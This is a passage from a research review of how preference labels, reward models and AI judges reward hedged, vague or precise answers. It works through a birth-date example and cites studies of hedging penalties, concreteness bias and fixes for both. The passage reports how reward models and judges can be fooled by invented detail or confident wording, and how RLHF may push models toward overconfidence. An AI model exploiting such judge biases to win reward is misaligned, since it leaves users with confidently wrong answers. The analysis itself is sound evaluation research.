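The helpfulness rubric rewards a response for saying more, but not for being more precise. An accurate and useful response gets 3, and only one with extensive or in-depth information gets 4 or 5. A response with significant errors gets 1, however comprehensive it is.

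GPT-4 also seems to have favoured detail where the rubric did not require it. In a sample from *UltraFeedback*, a user asks for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. GPT-4 scored four responses for instruction following, meaning whether they met the user's goal and restrictions. It gave 3 to a short response recommending the morning or afternoon and 4 to a somewhat longer one, citing a lack of detail both times. Two longer responses got 5. This is a single example, but it suggests that a judge's own preferences can add to any in the instructions.

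### When the rater believes the wrong date

A rater who knows Bils's birthday never ranks the wrong date above the year under any of these schemes. The results change if the rater, or the reference answer, has the date as 22 March:

| Scheme | Winner if the rater knows the date | Winner if the rater believes the wrong date |
|---|---|---|
| Meena | year | tie |
| TruthfulQA | year | wrong date |
| Exam guide | tie, both fail | wrong date |
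| HelpSteer2-Preference | year | wrong date |
| UltraFeedback honesty scale | year | tie |

Rewarding completeness is sensible if raters can tell which complete answers are true, but otherwise it favours invented detail. NVIDIA's instruction to search the internet should help, although it applies only when raters are unsure.

### Guidance for assistants and guidance for raters

*UltraFeedback* also includes principles for the models that produced the responses. Under the honesty principle, an assistant should use words such as "I guess" and "perhaps" about unfamiliar matters, and answer "I don't know" if necessary. On the honesty scale, however, a correct answer loses a point for hedging.

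AI developers' public guidelines on how their assistants should behave are closer to this principle than to the scale. Even if a guideline asks for candour about uncertainty, outsiders would need to see the raters' instructions to know how many points a rater takes off for "I think", or whether "1958" counts as incomplete.

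## What do existing preference datasets reward?

Preference labels show what raters did, rather than what developers asked them to do. Researchers have studied hedging in public preference data in some detail, but they know much less about grain size, or how specific an answer is, because the responses in existing pairs rarely differ in grain size alone.

### How often raters choose hedged answers

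Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for expressions of doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe") and certainty ("I'm 100% certain") in four datasets used to train an open reward model. One is Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" comparisons, and two are from OpenAI. The fourth is called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", so not all of the material is human work.

If raters ignored a feature, it would be equally common in chosen and rejected texts.

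| Text contains | Chosen texts | Rejected texts | How often such a text won |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expression of doubt | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47.1% |
| An expression of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48.0% |

The last column follows from the other two. In 1,000 pairs, raters would choose about 45 hedged texts and reject about 50. Both differences are statistically significant but very small.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the types of text directly. Raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty. They chose plain texts 9% more often than texts that expressed certainty. These gaps are not additive, because the last two sum to about 17%, while the gap between plain and hedged texts was 9%.

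Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt, not in favour of certainty. The table clearly shows that raters didn't favour certainty, but texts expressing it did almost as badly as hedged ones, and raters seem to have slightly preferred texts that expressed neither. A coarse answer such as "1958" expresses neither, so these counts give no reason to expect raters to mark it down.

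The counts also don't show that raters disliked the hedges themselves. Raters may have rejected hedged answers because those answers were wrong more often. In another part of the study, Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, mostly with instructions to express their confidence. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers.

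Even a small preference can matter in training. If a hedged answer won 47.1% of comparisons with a plain one, a model that used to hedge half of its answers would hedge only 24% of them under the idealised solution for RLHF with $\tau = 0.1$.

### A reward model, base models and a trivia game

Zhou and colleagues next tested the reward model trained on these datasets. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", each followed by only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt scored −1.86.

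If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.9 points between plain and doubtful openings implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. The labels don't show a preference anywhere near that strong. The test used fragments without an answer, unlike most of what raters compared, so we can't tell from it how much a hedge lowers the score of a complete reply.

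They also compared models before and after RLHF. In the GPT-3 family, they tested a base model, a version trained on sample answers, and a version trained with RLHF. For Llama 2, they compared the base models with the RLHF-trained chat models. The base models and the GPT-3 version trained on sample answers expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the RLHF models expressed certainty more often.

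Zhou and colleagues therefore trace the overconfidence to RLHF. The GPT-3 comparison supports this, because the change appeared only in the last version. But the labels they examined do not favour expressions of certainty, so those labels do not directly explain why the RLHF models used more such expressions. OpenAI and Meta, which made these models, may also have trained them on other labels.

A trivia game shows how people interpret these phrases. Twenty-five people saw questions about little-known capitals and the first words of a reply from an imaginary AI called Marvin, but not the answer itself. They said whether they would rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it 86% of the time after a plain opening, 89% after a certain one and 10% after a doubtful one. They thus treated an unhedged answer almost as if Marvin had said it was sure.

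Three more groups played 50 rounds with full answers and feedback. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. In one group, Marvin expressed certainty when it was right and doubt when it was wrong, and players made the correct decision 97% of the time.

In another group, Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds. Its wording was reliable in the remaining 30 rounds, but players made the correct decision in only 86% of them. When Marvin instead hedged five correct answers, players made the correct decision in 98% of the later rounds.

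Hedges can therefore be very useful to people who have something to lose from a wrong answer, but raters usually don't. The game did not test coarse answers, because Marvin always named a single city.

### Finding what raters reward without guessing in advance

Zhou and colleagues had to decide beforehand which phrases to look for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-step method that finds the features first and then tests whether they predict raters' choices.

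1. **Find the differences.** A language model converts each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one response's embedding from the other's. They then train a small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the result using 32 features, of which only about four apply to a typical pair.
2. **Describe them.** For each feature, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep it only if the results correlate significantly with the feature.
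3. **Test them against the labels.** A logistic regression predicts the rater's choice from one feature and the difference in word count. The effect of the feature is therefore an estimate for responses of equal length.

Each effect is a change in win rate, calculated as a response's chance of winning when it has more of the feature minus its chance when the other response has more. An effect of −14 points therefore means that the response with more of the feature wins about 43% of the time and the other wins about 57%.

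Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. The table shows the effects most relevant to hedging, some from the full lists in their 2025 preprint. The last column gives each effect as a win rate.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Effect, in points | Approximate win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 39.5% |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 43% |
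| PRISM | expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 45% |
| PRISM | asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 46% |
| Community Alignment | makes the answer depend on the person's circumstances | +1 | 50.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | hedging and tentative language | +3 | 51.5% |
| Reddit | gives a definitive answer | +8 | 54% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | definitive guidance instead of hedging or refusing | +9 | 54.5% |

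Zhou and colleagues also used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data. Hedged texts won about 47% of the time across their four datasets, compared with 43% for Movva and colleagues' feature. Part of the difference may be that this feature combines uncertainty with deflection. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different embedding model, the closest matching feature described a response that deflects the question by expressing confusion or lack of knowledge. Such a response is closer to abstaining than to giving a hedged answer like "I think it was 1 December 1958".

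PRISM shows that what raters reward depends on the subject. People can want balance on a moral question and a direct answer about a date. PRISM's participants often discussed contentious issues such as abortion and religion, and they marked responses down for asserting definitive opinions. But they also marked responses down, by 14 points, for declining to express any personal opinion.

The Reddit result comes from votes on comments, not from raters comparing AI responses. Reddit users also favoured flippant jokes, which raters in HH-RLHF marked down. A developer who combines such datasets may train a reward model on conflicting preferences.

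These features capture much of what raters respond to, but not all of it. In predicting choices, they improved on chance by about two thirds as much as a full reward model did. Their descriptions are also rough, with an average correlation of 0.33 between feature and description across all the features, including those the researchers later dropped. The effects are correlations, so a feature may predict a choice without having caused it.

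The researchers tried to remove questions with objectively correct answers because they expected correctness to dominate the labels on those questions and doubted that embeddings would record it. Their results therefore mostly concern advice, opinions and creative requests. This is the most important limitation for a question like Mark Bils's date of birth, where raters might have to choose between "1958" and "22 March 1958".

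### Hedging when accuracy is held constant

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) did include factual accuracy in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They analysed about 128,000 votes from Arena (also known as LMArena), a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. An AI judge scored each response's accuracy from 0 to 10, and another model marked its wording as tentative or assertive. The researchers then estimated how each feature affected votes while holding accuracy, length, formatting and model identity constant.

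Tentative wording lowered a response's Bradley–Terry score by 0.10, so for an average user, a tentative response would win about 47.5% of the time against an otherwise identical one. Assertive wording lowered the score by 0.05, for a win rate of about 48.8%. As in Zhou's counts, responses that were neither tentative nor assertive did slightly better than both.

This suggests that people dislike hedges a little, and not only because hedged answers are more often wrong. But the penalty for hedging is slightly smaller than the 0.13 penalty for a drop in accuracy from 10 to 9.

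Movva and colleagues used the same two releases of Arena votes and found a much larger effect, with cautious, noncommittal responses winning about 39.5% of the time. They controlled only for length and left out most factual questions. Their feature for noncommittal responses also covers disclaimers and hypothetical framing, which can amount to not answering. The comparison suggests that users object far more to evasive answers than to an occasional "perhaps".

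Users' preferences also varied a good deal. The estimated spread implies that about 37% of users would prefer the tentative response, although the spread is uncertain. Fradkin and colleagues point out that some of it may come from individual users wanting different things at different times.

Accuracy mattered more than any other feature, but mainly when a response was inaccurate. An average user would choose a response scoring 7 for accuracy over one scoring 3 about 73% of the time, but would choose a response with a perfect score over one scoring 7 only 57% of the time. For comparison, a response one standard deviation longer than the other won 60% of the time. According to the model, about 16% of users gave accuracy no weight.

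If the judge gave "1958" a 10 and the wrong date a 3, the model would predict that the year wins 79% of the time. That figure is probably too high when users can't recognise the date as wrong, because the model treats all responses with the same score alike, whether or not they are obviously bad. It also has no measure of grain size.

### What the data show about level of detail

Some of the features that Movva and colleagues found describe how concrete a response is, and these are the closest to grain size.

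| Dataset | Feature of the response | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | concrete suggestions, without reframing the question as an ethical or philosophical one | +36 |
| Community Alignment | actionable steps over abstract advice about mindset | +17 |
| Reddit | omits measurements, exact data and links | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | specific, actionable details | +6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | a specific tactic or example | +1 |
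| Reddit | concrete, actionable advice | 0 |
| PRISM | concrete, actionable suggestions | −1 |

The two large effects come from Community Alignment, which was built by asking one model for four responses expressing different values. Some responses answered the question, and others turned it into a discussion of something else. For example, a person who asked what to wear to a formal event might get a lecture on sustainable fashion. Raters who preferred the practical response may have wanted relevance rather than detail.

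Concrete advice also isn't necessarily more precise. "Go for a walk" is more concrete than "learn to accept change", but neither is a more precise version of the other. "Walk for 35 minutes" is a more precise version of "go for a walk", and none of these features isolates that kind of difference.

The Reddit feature for measurements and exact data comes closest to measuring precision, and people preferred responses that left these out. But the feature also covers links, so readers may have been reacting to those. They may also have preferred comments without figures because those were more personal or easier to read.

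Holding length constant may also hide part of any reward for precision, because precise answers are often longer. If two responses are equally long and only one gives exact figures, the other must use its words for something else, such as an explanation. The estimate then compares exact figures with that other content rather than with less precise figures.

No published dataset or experiment appears to have asked people rating AI answers to choose between a correct coarse answer and a wrong precise one. Yaniv and Foster's question about the United Nations offered that choice, but the answers were numerical ranges and participants could see the correct answer. The cautious and assertive responses in Hosking's experiment differed in content as well as tone. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human votes on vague rewrites, which change more than the precision of the answer.

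*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) sets up a similar choice for language models. For sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in", it compares a specific ending, "Victoria", with generic ones such as "a region in his country". It also replaces the real names with invented ones that the models would almost never have seen in training. A cooperative speaker who had never heard of the person would choose a generic ending.

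The models strongly favored specific endings even for the invented people. Yet a simple classifier could tell real names from invented ones using the models' internal activity. Srinivas and colleagues used the Pythia models, which were trained only on text, not on preference labels. Models can therefore develop a tendency to name specifics before any rater is involved, perhaps because writers seldom begin "Allan Peiper was born in" unless they know where.

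The missing experiment would be simple to run. Raters would choose between answers such as "1958" and "22 March 1958", with and without a way to check them. The precise answer would have to be right in some pairs, since otherwise raters could learn to always choose the less precise one.

The number of comparisons needed depends on the size of the effect. If the coarse answer won 47% of the time, as the hedged texts did in Zhou's data, it would take about 2,200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split. If raters split 90% to 10%, as Yaniv and Foster's participants did, a dozen would be enough.

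### Do the labels record stable preferences?

All of this assumes that a label records something the rater prefers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels do not. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion about, and may answer differently when asked again. People also form preferences on the spot, based on whatever the question brings to mind.

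Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such instability in two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two very similar exchanges, and the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the share was 36%, but with a looser test of similarity.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, a person rated the same prompt and response more than once. The researchers judged that 25 of these cases reflected no real preference and that 14 reflected a preference formed on the spot. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, though it is hard to say what a good rating for that reply would be. The 44 cases include only ratings that differed by at least 15 points, so they do not show how often people contradict themselves.

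Ratings may be less stable than choices, because a person can use the scale differently on different days and still prefer the same response. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested the stability of choices by having ten people compare the same pairs of AI responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

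The 68% has two possible explanations. People may have a fixed preference in 36% of comparisons and choose at random in the other 64%, where half of their choices would match by chance. Or they may lean towards one response in every comparison and choose it 80% of the time, in which case they would make the same choice twice in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of cases. The first explanation supports Ghafouri's objection, while under the second every label carries some information. The sample is too small to show which is right, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

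Random choices cannot by themselves create a preference for one kind of answer. If a share $u$ of labels are coin tosses and the others favour a feature at a rate $w$, the observed win rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}u + (1-u)\,w$$

which is always closer to 50% than $w$ is. If 64% of Zhou's labels were coin tosses, the 47.1% win rate for hedged texts would mean that the remaining labels favoured them only 42% of the time. Instability of this kind would make the bias against hedging look smaller than it is.

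Instability can also bias labels in one direction, and collecting more labels does not remove that bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesises that stress and other working conditions have this effect, but presents no data. For example, if tired raters were more likely to accept an exact date without checking it, the labels would favour exact dates however many raters took part.

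Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The finding concerns judgments of harm and may not apply to factual questions.

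They accept that preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better. A rater who knows that Bils was not born in March should reject "22 March 1958" every time. The choice between "1958" and "1 December 1958" is more likely to vary, because both are correct and the value of the extra precision depends on what the rater imagines the user wants.

Raters may disagree with each other even when each has a stable view. *Diverging Preferences (2024)* examined why raters disagreed in two datasets and found that some disagreements were about taste and others about refusals. Raters also disagreed over errors, which some may have missed and others may have thought unimportant. They could easily disagree for either reason about an answer that gives the right year but the wrong day. Asking each rater to judge the same pair twice, once without context and once for someone who needs the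 exact date, would help show whether they disagree about the facts, the user's needs or neither.

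## Do reward models copy the raters' preference or distort it?

A reward model that copied the raters' preference would choose between two new responses as the raters would. One study tested this for vague answers by giving people and reward models the same pairs. Other studies instead compared the judgments of reward models and AI judges with the correct answer, and found that exact detail and confident wording often led to errors.

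### A weakness for vague overviews

Bharadwaj and colleagues applied their paired rewrites to five features: vagueness, length, jargon, list structure and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). They tested vagueness on 100 questions about research on language technology. They reasoned that a scientific question needs a specific answer, so a preference for a vague answer would be a clear flaw.

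GPT-4o answered each question and rewrote its answer twice. The first rewrite had to sound comprehensive by touching on many aspects of the topic in little detail. The second made this overview more precise and concrete, at about the same length, by going deeper into the most relevant aspect. Judges then compared the two rewrites.

One question was about how researchers have studied generating clarifying questions. The specific response named two families of language model, BERT and GPT, and explained that developers can train such models on ambiguous dialogues. The vague response gave a phrase or two each to objectives, data, technological approaches, evaluation, applications, challenges and future directions.

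Paid raters judged the pairs for the other four features. The vagueness pairs needed specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those and took the majority view. Their agreement rate was 85.7%, with a two-to-one split counted as two thirds, so all three agreed on about 57% of the pairs. They knew the experiment's purpose and could probably recognise the vague rewrites. Their votes are therefore better evidence of what experts consider a good answer than of what ordinary raters would choose.

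| Feature exaggerated in the rewrite | How often four reward models chose it, on average | How often people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | about as often |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than 50% of the vagueness pairs, so a coin toss would have matched the experts at least as well. This doesn't mean that the models had the experts' preference backwards. Suppose that people chose the vague response in a share $H$ of pairs and that the models' choices had nothing to do with theirs. The two would disagree in a share

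$$0.61\,(1-H) + 0.39\,H$$

of pairs, which is between 50% and 61% whenever $H$ is below one half. With 100 pairs, 61% is also only about two standard errors above an even split. The models' main fault here was that they did not share the experts' dislike of vague answers.

Some of the 61% may reflect a preference for structure rather than vagueness. The same reward models nearly always chose the more structured of two responses, and in the example above, the vague response is a series of labelled points while the specific one is ordinary prose.

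The researchers also tested three general-purpose models as AI judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models too chose the vague version more often than people did. Their judgments differed most from people's on vagueness and length.

None of these vague responses was just a less precise answer. If GPT-4o had been asked for Mark Bils's date of birth under the same instruction, it would probably have written a paragraph about his generation, education and career instead of answering "1958".

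### Did the preference come from the labels?

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one response in a pair had a list structure, the label favoured that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

For every rewritten pair, they then took the difference in each feature between the two responses and correlated it with which response was chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people, a slight preference against the exaggerated features, and +0.36 for a strong reward model, a clear preference for them.

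The training labels explain some of this gap but not the part about vagueness, because the correlation for vagueness was about the same in the labels as among the human judges. The reward models' tolerance of vague answers therefore seems to come from something else, perhaps features that often accompany vagueness, such as lists.

Jargon shows a different pattern. The labels slightly favoured it, people who compared the rewrites mostly rejected it, and the reward models fell in between, closer to the labels. In ordinary data, a response with technical terms may also be the more expert one, in which case raters who want expertise will produce labels that favour jargon. A reward model can copy those labels quite faithfully and still not match the same raters' preferences when two responses differ only in jargon. Grain size could cause the same problem, since precise answers in ordinary data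 often come from models with more knowledge.

### A weakness for concrete detail

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns in the mistakes of six AI judges and tested each suspected pattern on further examples. They called one of the patterns that held up "concreteness bias", the tendency to find a response more credible because it contains specific details, such as figures, citations of authorities or technical terms.

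Their test for it has only 14 pairs, each shown in both orders. GPT-4o chose correctly in 26 of the 28 comparisons, GPT-3.5 in 17, and PandaLM, a model trained specifically for judging, in only 4. Two of the four reward models they tested made no mistakes, and the other two were right 71% and 57% of the time.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a larger test called JudgeBiasBench. (They are a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who counted hedges in preference data.) They took pairs that people had labelled and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to remove concrete detail from the better response and add some to the worse one. They then kept the 362 pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the better response still better.

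In the researchers' illustration, one response says that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the other says that 0.110 is 0.20 greater than 0.90. The second response is false, but it has an extra decimal place and states an exact difference. This resembles the choice between "1958" and "22 March 1958", although the worse response in a human-labelled pair may contain no false statement.

The table shows the share of a judge's correct choices that became wrong after the rewriting. The last column comes from a parallel test, in which the rewriting made the worse response sound more certain and the better one less certain.

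| Judge | Type | Concrete detail | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | general-purpose model | 1.4% | 9.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | general-purpose model | 1.7% | 5.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | general-purpose model | 45.5% | 35.3% |
| Auto-J 13B | trained to write judgments | 75.1% | 45.5% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | reward model | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | reward model | 18.3% | 21.6% |
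| Llama 3.1 8B Base RM | reward model | 38.2% | 20.6% |

Any rewriting can change a judgment, regardless of the feature it adds, so small figures in this table mean little. Across all the benchmark's features that apply to reward models, Skywork V2 went from right to wrong 288 times and from wrong to right 243 times, a difference that could be due to chance. The older Skywork v0.2 went from right to wrong 499 times and from wrong to right 230 times, which is a clear bias. Concreteness bias therefore seems to be serious in some judges and slight, at most, in the best of those tested.

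*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for biases. Each test question has one objectively correct answer and one subtly wrong one. A larger model rewrites the wrong answers to display a suspected bias, and the bias counts as real if the judge then makes more mistakes. Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model, chose the wrong answer about 37% of the time before any rewriting.

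| What the rewriting added to the wrong answer | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 36.7% | 37.5% |
| Numbers | 37.1% | 41.3% |
| Length | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Elaboration | 36.7% | 46.8% |

Stereotypes barely changed the error rate, which suggests that rewriting does little harm in itself. Numbers had a modest effect. Elaboration had a much larger effect, but length alone could account for about two thirds of it.

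The method found several biases in an even smaller judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, including "falsifiability bias", a preference for detailed and specific responses even if they are false, and "clarity bias", a preference for concise responses even if they are less detailed. But this judge was wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs, so it was almost guessing, and the method accepted any bias that raised the error rate at all. The names of the biases are therefore weak evidence of what the judge was responding to.

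Lai and colleagues also combined ten of the biases into a harder test, which raised the average error rate of five strong judges by 25.9 percentage points. GPT-4o misjudged 74.7% of the pairs in this test. But they had kept only pairs that another model had misjudged, and the results do not separate the effect of detail from the effects of the other biases.

### How both weaknesses can exist together

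AI judges tolerate vagueness and also overrate detail. A judge can make both errors if it relies on signs of knowledge without checking whether the knowledge is there. The vague responses that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested make claims about so many aspects of a topic that they look comprehensive, and the claims are so general that a judge will rarely catch a false one. In the concreteness tests, the worse response looks well informed because it is exact.

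A judge that gave no credit for specific detail would do badly on the vagueness pairs and well on the concreteness pairs, and one that always chose the more specific response would do the reverse. Skywork v0.2, which was tested in both studies, was one of the four reward models that on average chose the vague version about 61% of the time. Adding concrete detail to the worse response reversed 18.3% of its correct choices.

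"1958" is neither comprehensive nor exact, so the vagueness results give little reason to think that reward models over-reward it. The concreteness results give some reason to think that "22 March 1958" could score higher. How often that happens would depend on the reward model and on whether the model has any information about Bils.

### Hedged answers

For hedges, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set out how a reward model should rank four versions of an answer if it is capable of answering the question:

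$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

$C$ is a correct answer, $I$ is an incorrect one, and $+U$ means that the answer expresses uncertainty. A plain correct answer should score highest and a plain incorrect answer lowest, because an incorrect answer does less harm if it expresses uncertainty.

One study tested five reward models on four sets of questions with known answers. The plain version of each response was "The answer is" followed by the answer, and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

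When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9 points for the oldest model to 31 for the smallest of the newer ones. Skywork V2, which led a standard ranking of reward models, fell from about 73% to 46%, which is worse than guessing.

This penalty is much heavier than the small one Fradkin and colleagues found among Arena users. For these reward models, a hedge often outweighed the difference between a right and a wrong answer. However, the two studies used different responses, and "I'm not entirely sure" is a stronger hedge than "perhaps". Skywork V2 was also wrong on about 27% of the plain pairs, so its scores often didn't clearly separate right answers from wrong ones. Even a small penalty can reverse a ranking when the scores are close.

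How often a reward model prefers the plain version of an answer to the hedged one can exaggerate how strongly it prefers it, because the model gives a response the same score every time. If it takes off a tenth of a point for a hedge, the plain version will win every comparison between otherwise identical answers, although the Bradley–Terry formula would predict that only 52.5% of raters prefer it.

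### Removing the hedging penalty from the model

Fein and colleagues found that they could remove most of the penalty without retraining. A reward model turns each response into sets of numbers, called activations, and calculates the score from the last set. The researchers collected the activations for many hedged answers and for the same answers without the hedge, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction $p$ that represents hedging.

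Before the model calculates a score, the method removes the part of the activations $h$ that lies along this direction:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the activations were two numbers, 3 and 4, and the first represented hedging, the new activations would be 0 and 4. The score could then no longer depend on the first number.

This reduced the average drop in accuracy from 22.6 points to about zero. The table shows the results for Skywork V2 on two of the question sets. With an ideal ranking, the first three rows would all be 100%.

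| How often the model preferred | General questions, before → after | Maths questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| A hedged correct answer to a plain wrong one | 66.8% → 81.1% | 26.5% → 68.1% |
| A hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one | 8.3% → 76.0% | 0.7% → 60.2% |
| A plain correct answer to a hedged correct one, if it knew the answer | 98.8% → 74.3% | 100% → 59.9% |
| A plain correct answer to a hedged correct one, if it did not | 87.2% → 23.1% | 100% → 50.8% |

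"Knew the answer" here means that the model ranked the plain answers correctly. The third row shows the method's drawback. Before the method was applied, the model rightly ranked a plain correct answer above the hedged version almost every time. Afterwards, it ranked the hedged version higher in a quarter of the general questions and two fifths of the maths questions.

But the last two rows also show that the model became better at judging when a hedge was appropriate. On the general questions, it usually preferred the plain version for questions it could answer correctly and the hedged version for those it could not. Before the change, it preferred the plain version in both cases.

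The average score on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. The researchers also looked at 257 cases from that test in which the change made the reward model choose a different response. GPT-5.1 rated the new choices 3.3 out of 10 for uncertainty, compared with 2.4 for the old ones. The method therefore had a small effect on ordinary responses, in addition to its effect on the sentence used to find the direction.

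In principle, developers could look for a grain-size direction in the same way, by comparing activations for answers such as "1 December 1958" and "1958". Removing it might do more harm than good, because precision often makes an answer better. Fein and colleagues had this problem with sycophancy when they removed the direction for agreeing with the user. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other loss.

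### What retraining costs

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on counterexamples. They took pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither response was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected response vague, and kept the original chosen response as the right choice. After training on 1,000 such pairs, the reward models chose the vague version in about 31% of the test pairs, down from 61%, and their disagreement with the experts fell by 22.8 percentage points. The 95% interval for that drop is wide, from about 9 to 36 points.

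Average scores on RewardBench, an earlier version of the general test, hardly changed. When the researchers trained the reward models on combined counterexamples for vagueness, length and jargon, the scores fell by about 0.9%, and the models still chose the vague version 38.5% of the time. Similar training increased disagreement with people from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, although both changes could be due to chance.

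The vagueness result may partly reflect how the researchers built the test. GPT-4o wrote the vague responses for both training and testing from the same instruction, so the reward models could have learned to recognise its style of overview. The vague response was also the wrong choice in every new pair, so those pairs gave the models no examples of when a general answer is appropriate.

JudgeBiasBench provides a clearer sign of overcorrection. Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B reward model on pairs whose rejected responses showed the biases in their test. The biases reversed 9.3% of its correct choices, compared with 31.2% for a model with ordinary training. But it was slightly less accurate on the unaltered pairs (77.2% instead of 79.8%) and on JudgeBench, a separate test of difficult questions (56.6% instead of 60.6%).

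After this training, however, the model was right on 83.7% of the altered pairs, compared with 77.2% of the originals. A judge that ignored the added features should do about equally well on both. The model seems to have learned to treat concrete detail, confident wording and the other added features as signs of a bad response, which is correct for most of the altered pairs but often wrong in ordinary use.

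Park and colleagues warned that a collection of counterexamples naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction, and that developers should use theirs only alongside other data. This can happen with length. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on maths answers and found that the oldest one favoured long answers, while newer ones, which developers had trained to avoid this, tended to mark them down. One newer model picked the correct answer over a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56% of the time when it was wordy. Such a model could also penalise a precise answer for being longer.

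### Human labels or model-written data?

These studies used different standards to decide which response was better, and this limits what they can show about copying.

| Study | Responses in the test | What counted as the right choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | written and rewritten by GPT-4o | the majority of three people who judged the same pair |
| Park and colleagues | from existing tests or written by hand | the response without a clear error |
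| Zhou, Huang and colleagues | existing responses, rewritten by Gemini | a human label from before the rewriting |
| Lai and colleagues | from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the wrong ones rewritten | the objectively correct answer |
| Fein and colleagues | known answers in fixed sentences | the objectively correct answer |

Only the first study had people judge the same pairs as the reward models, so only it can show that the models depart from human preferences. In the other studies, people might have made the same mistakes as the models. Hosking's raters missed most of the factual errors in assertive text, so a reward model that favors a wrong but exact figure may be accurately copying raters like them.

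Park and colleagues suspect that much of the bias in AI judges comes from model-written training data. GPT-4 had written most of the preferred responses in that data, so judges could learn to favour its style whatever the content. To counter this, the researchers created 8,504 pairs in which GPT-4, or Claude 3 Opus in about an eighth of cases, wrote the bad response. These responses contain serious errors but have the qualities that judges tend to like.

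The OffsetBias pairs later became part of the Skywork collection, which was used to train the reward models that penalized vague overviews so little. Training on pairs in which the more impressive response is wrong could have led those models to score detail lower. Nobody seems to have tested this by training the same models without the OffsetBias pairs. The three general-purpose judges also penalized vague overviews little, so the pairs can't be the whole explanation unless similar data had the same effect on those judges.

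The source of the penalty for hedging is equally hard to trace, because Fein and colleagues tested finished models without varying the training labels. A developer's instructions could also have contributed. The *UltraFeedback* honesty scale, for example, takes a point off a correct answer for expressing doubt.

When Lai and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on GPT-4's preferences from *UltraFeedback*, its error rate as a judge on RewardBench rose from 14.3% to 20.6%. When they added biased features to the rejected responses in the training data, the rate fell to 13.3%, although errors on safety questions still rose from 13.6% to 20.2%. This shows that labels from an AI judge can make another judge worse, but the experiment didn't test whether human labels for the same responses would have done better. Testing that would require training one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels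 for the same pairs, then comparing how they score "1958" and "22 March 1958".

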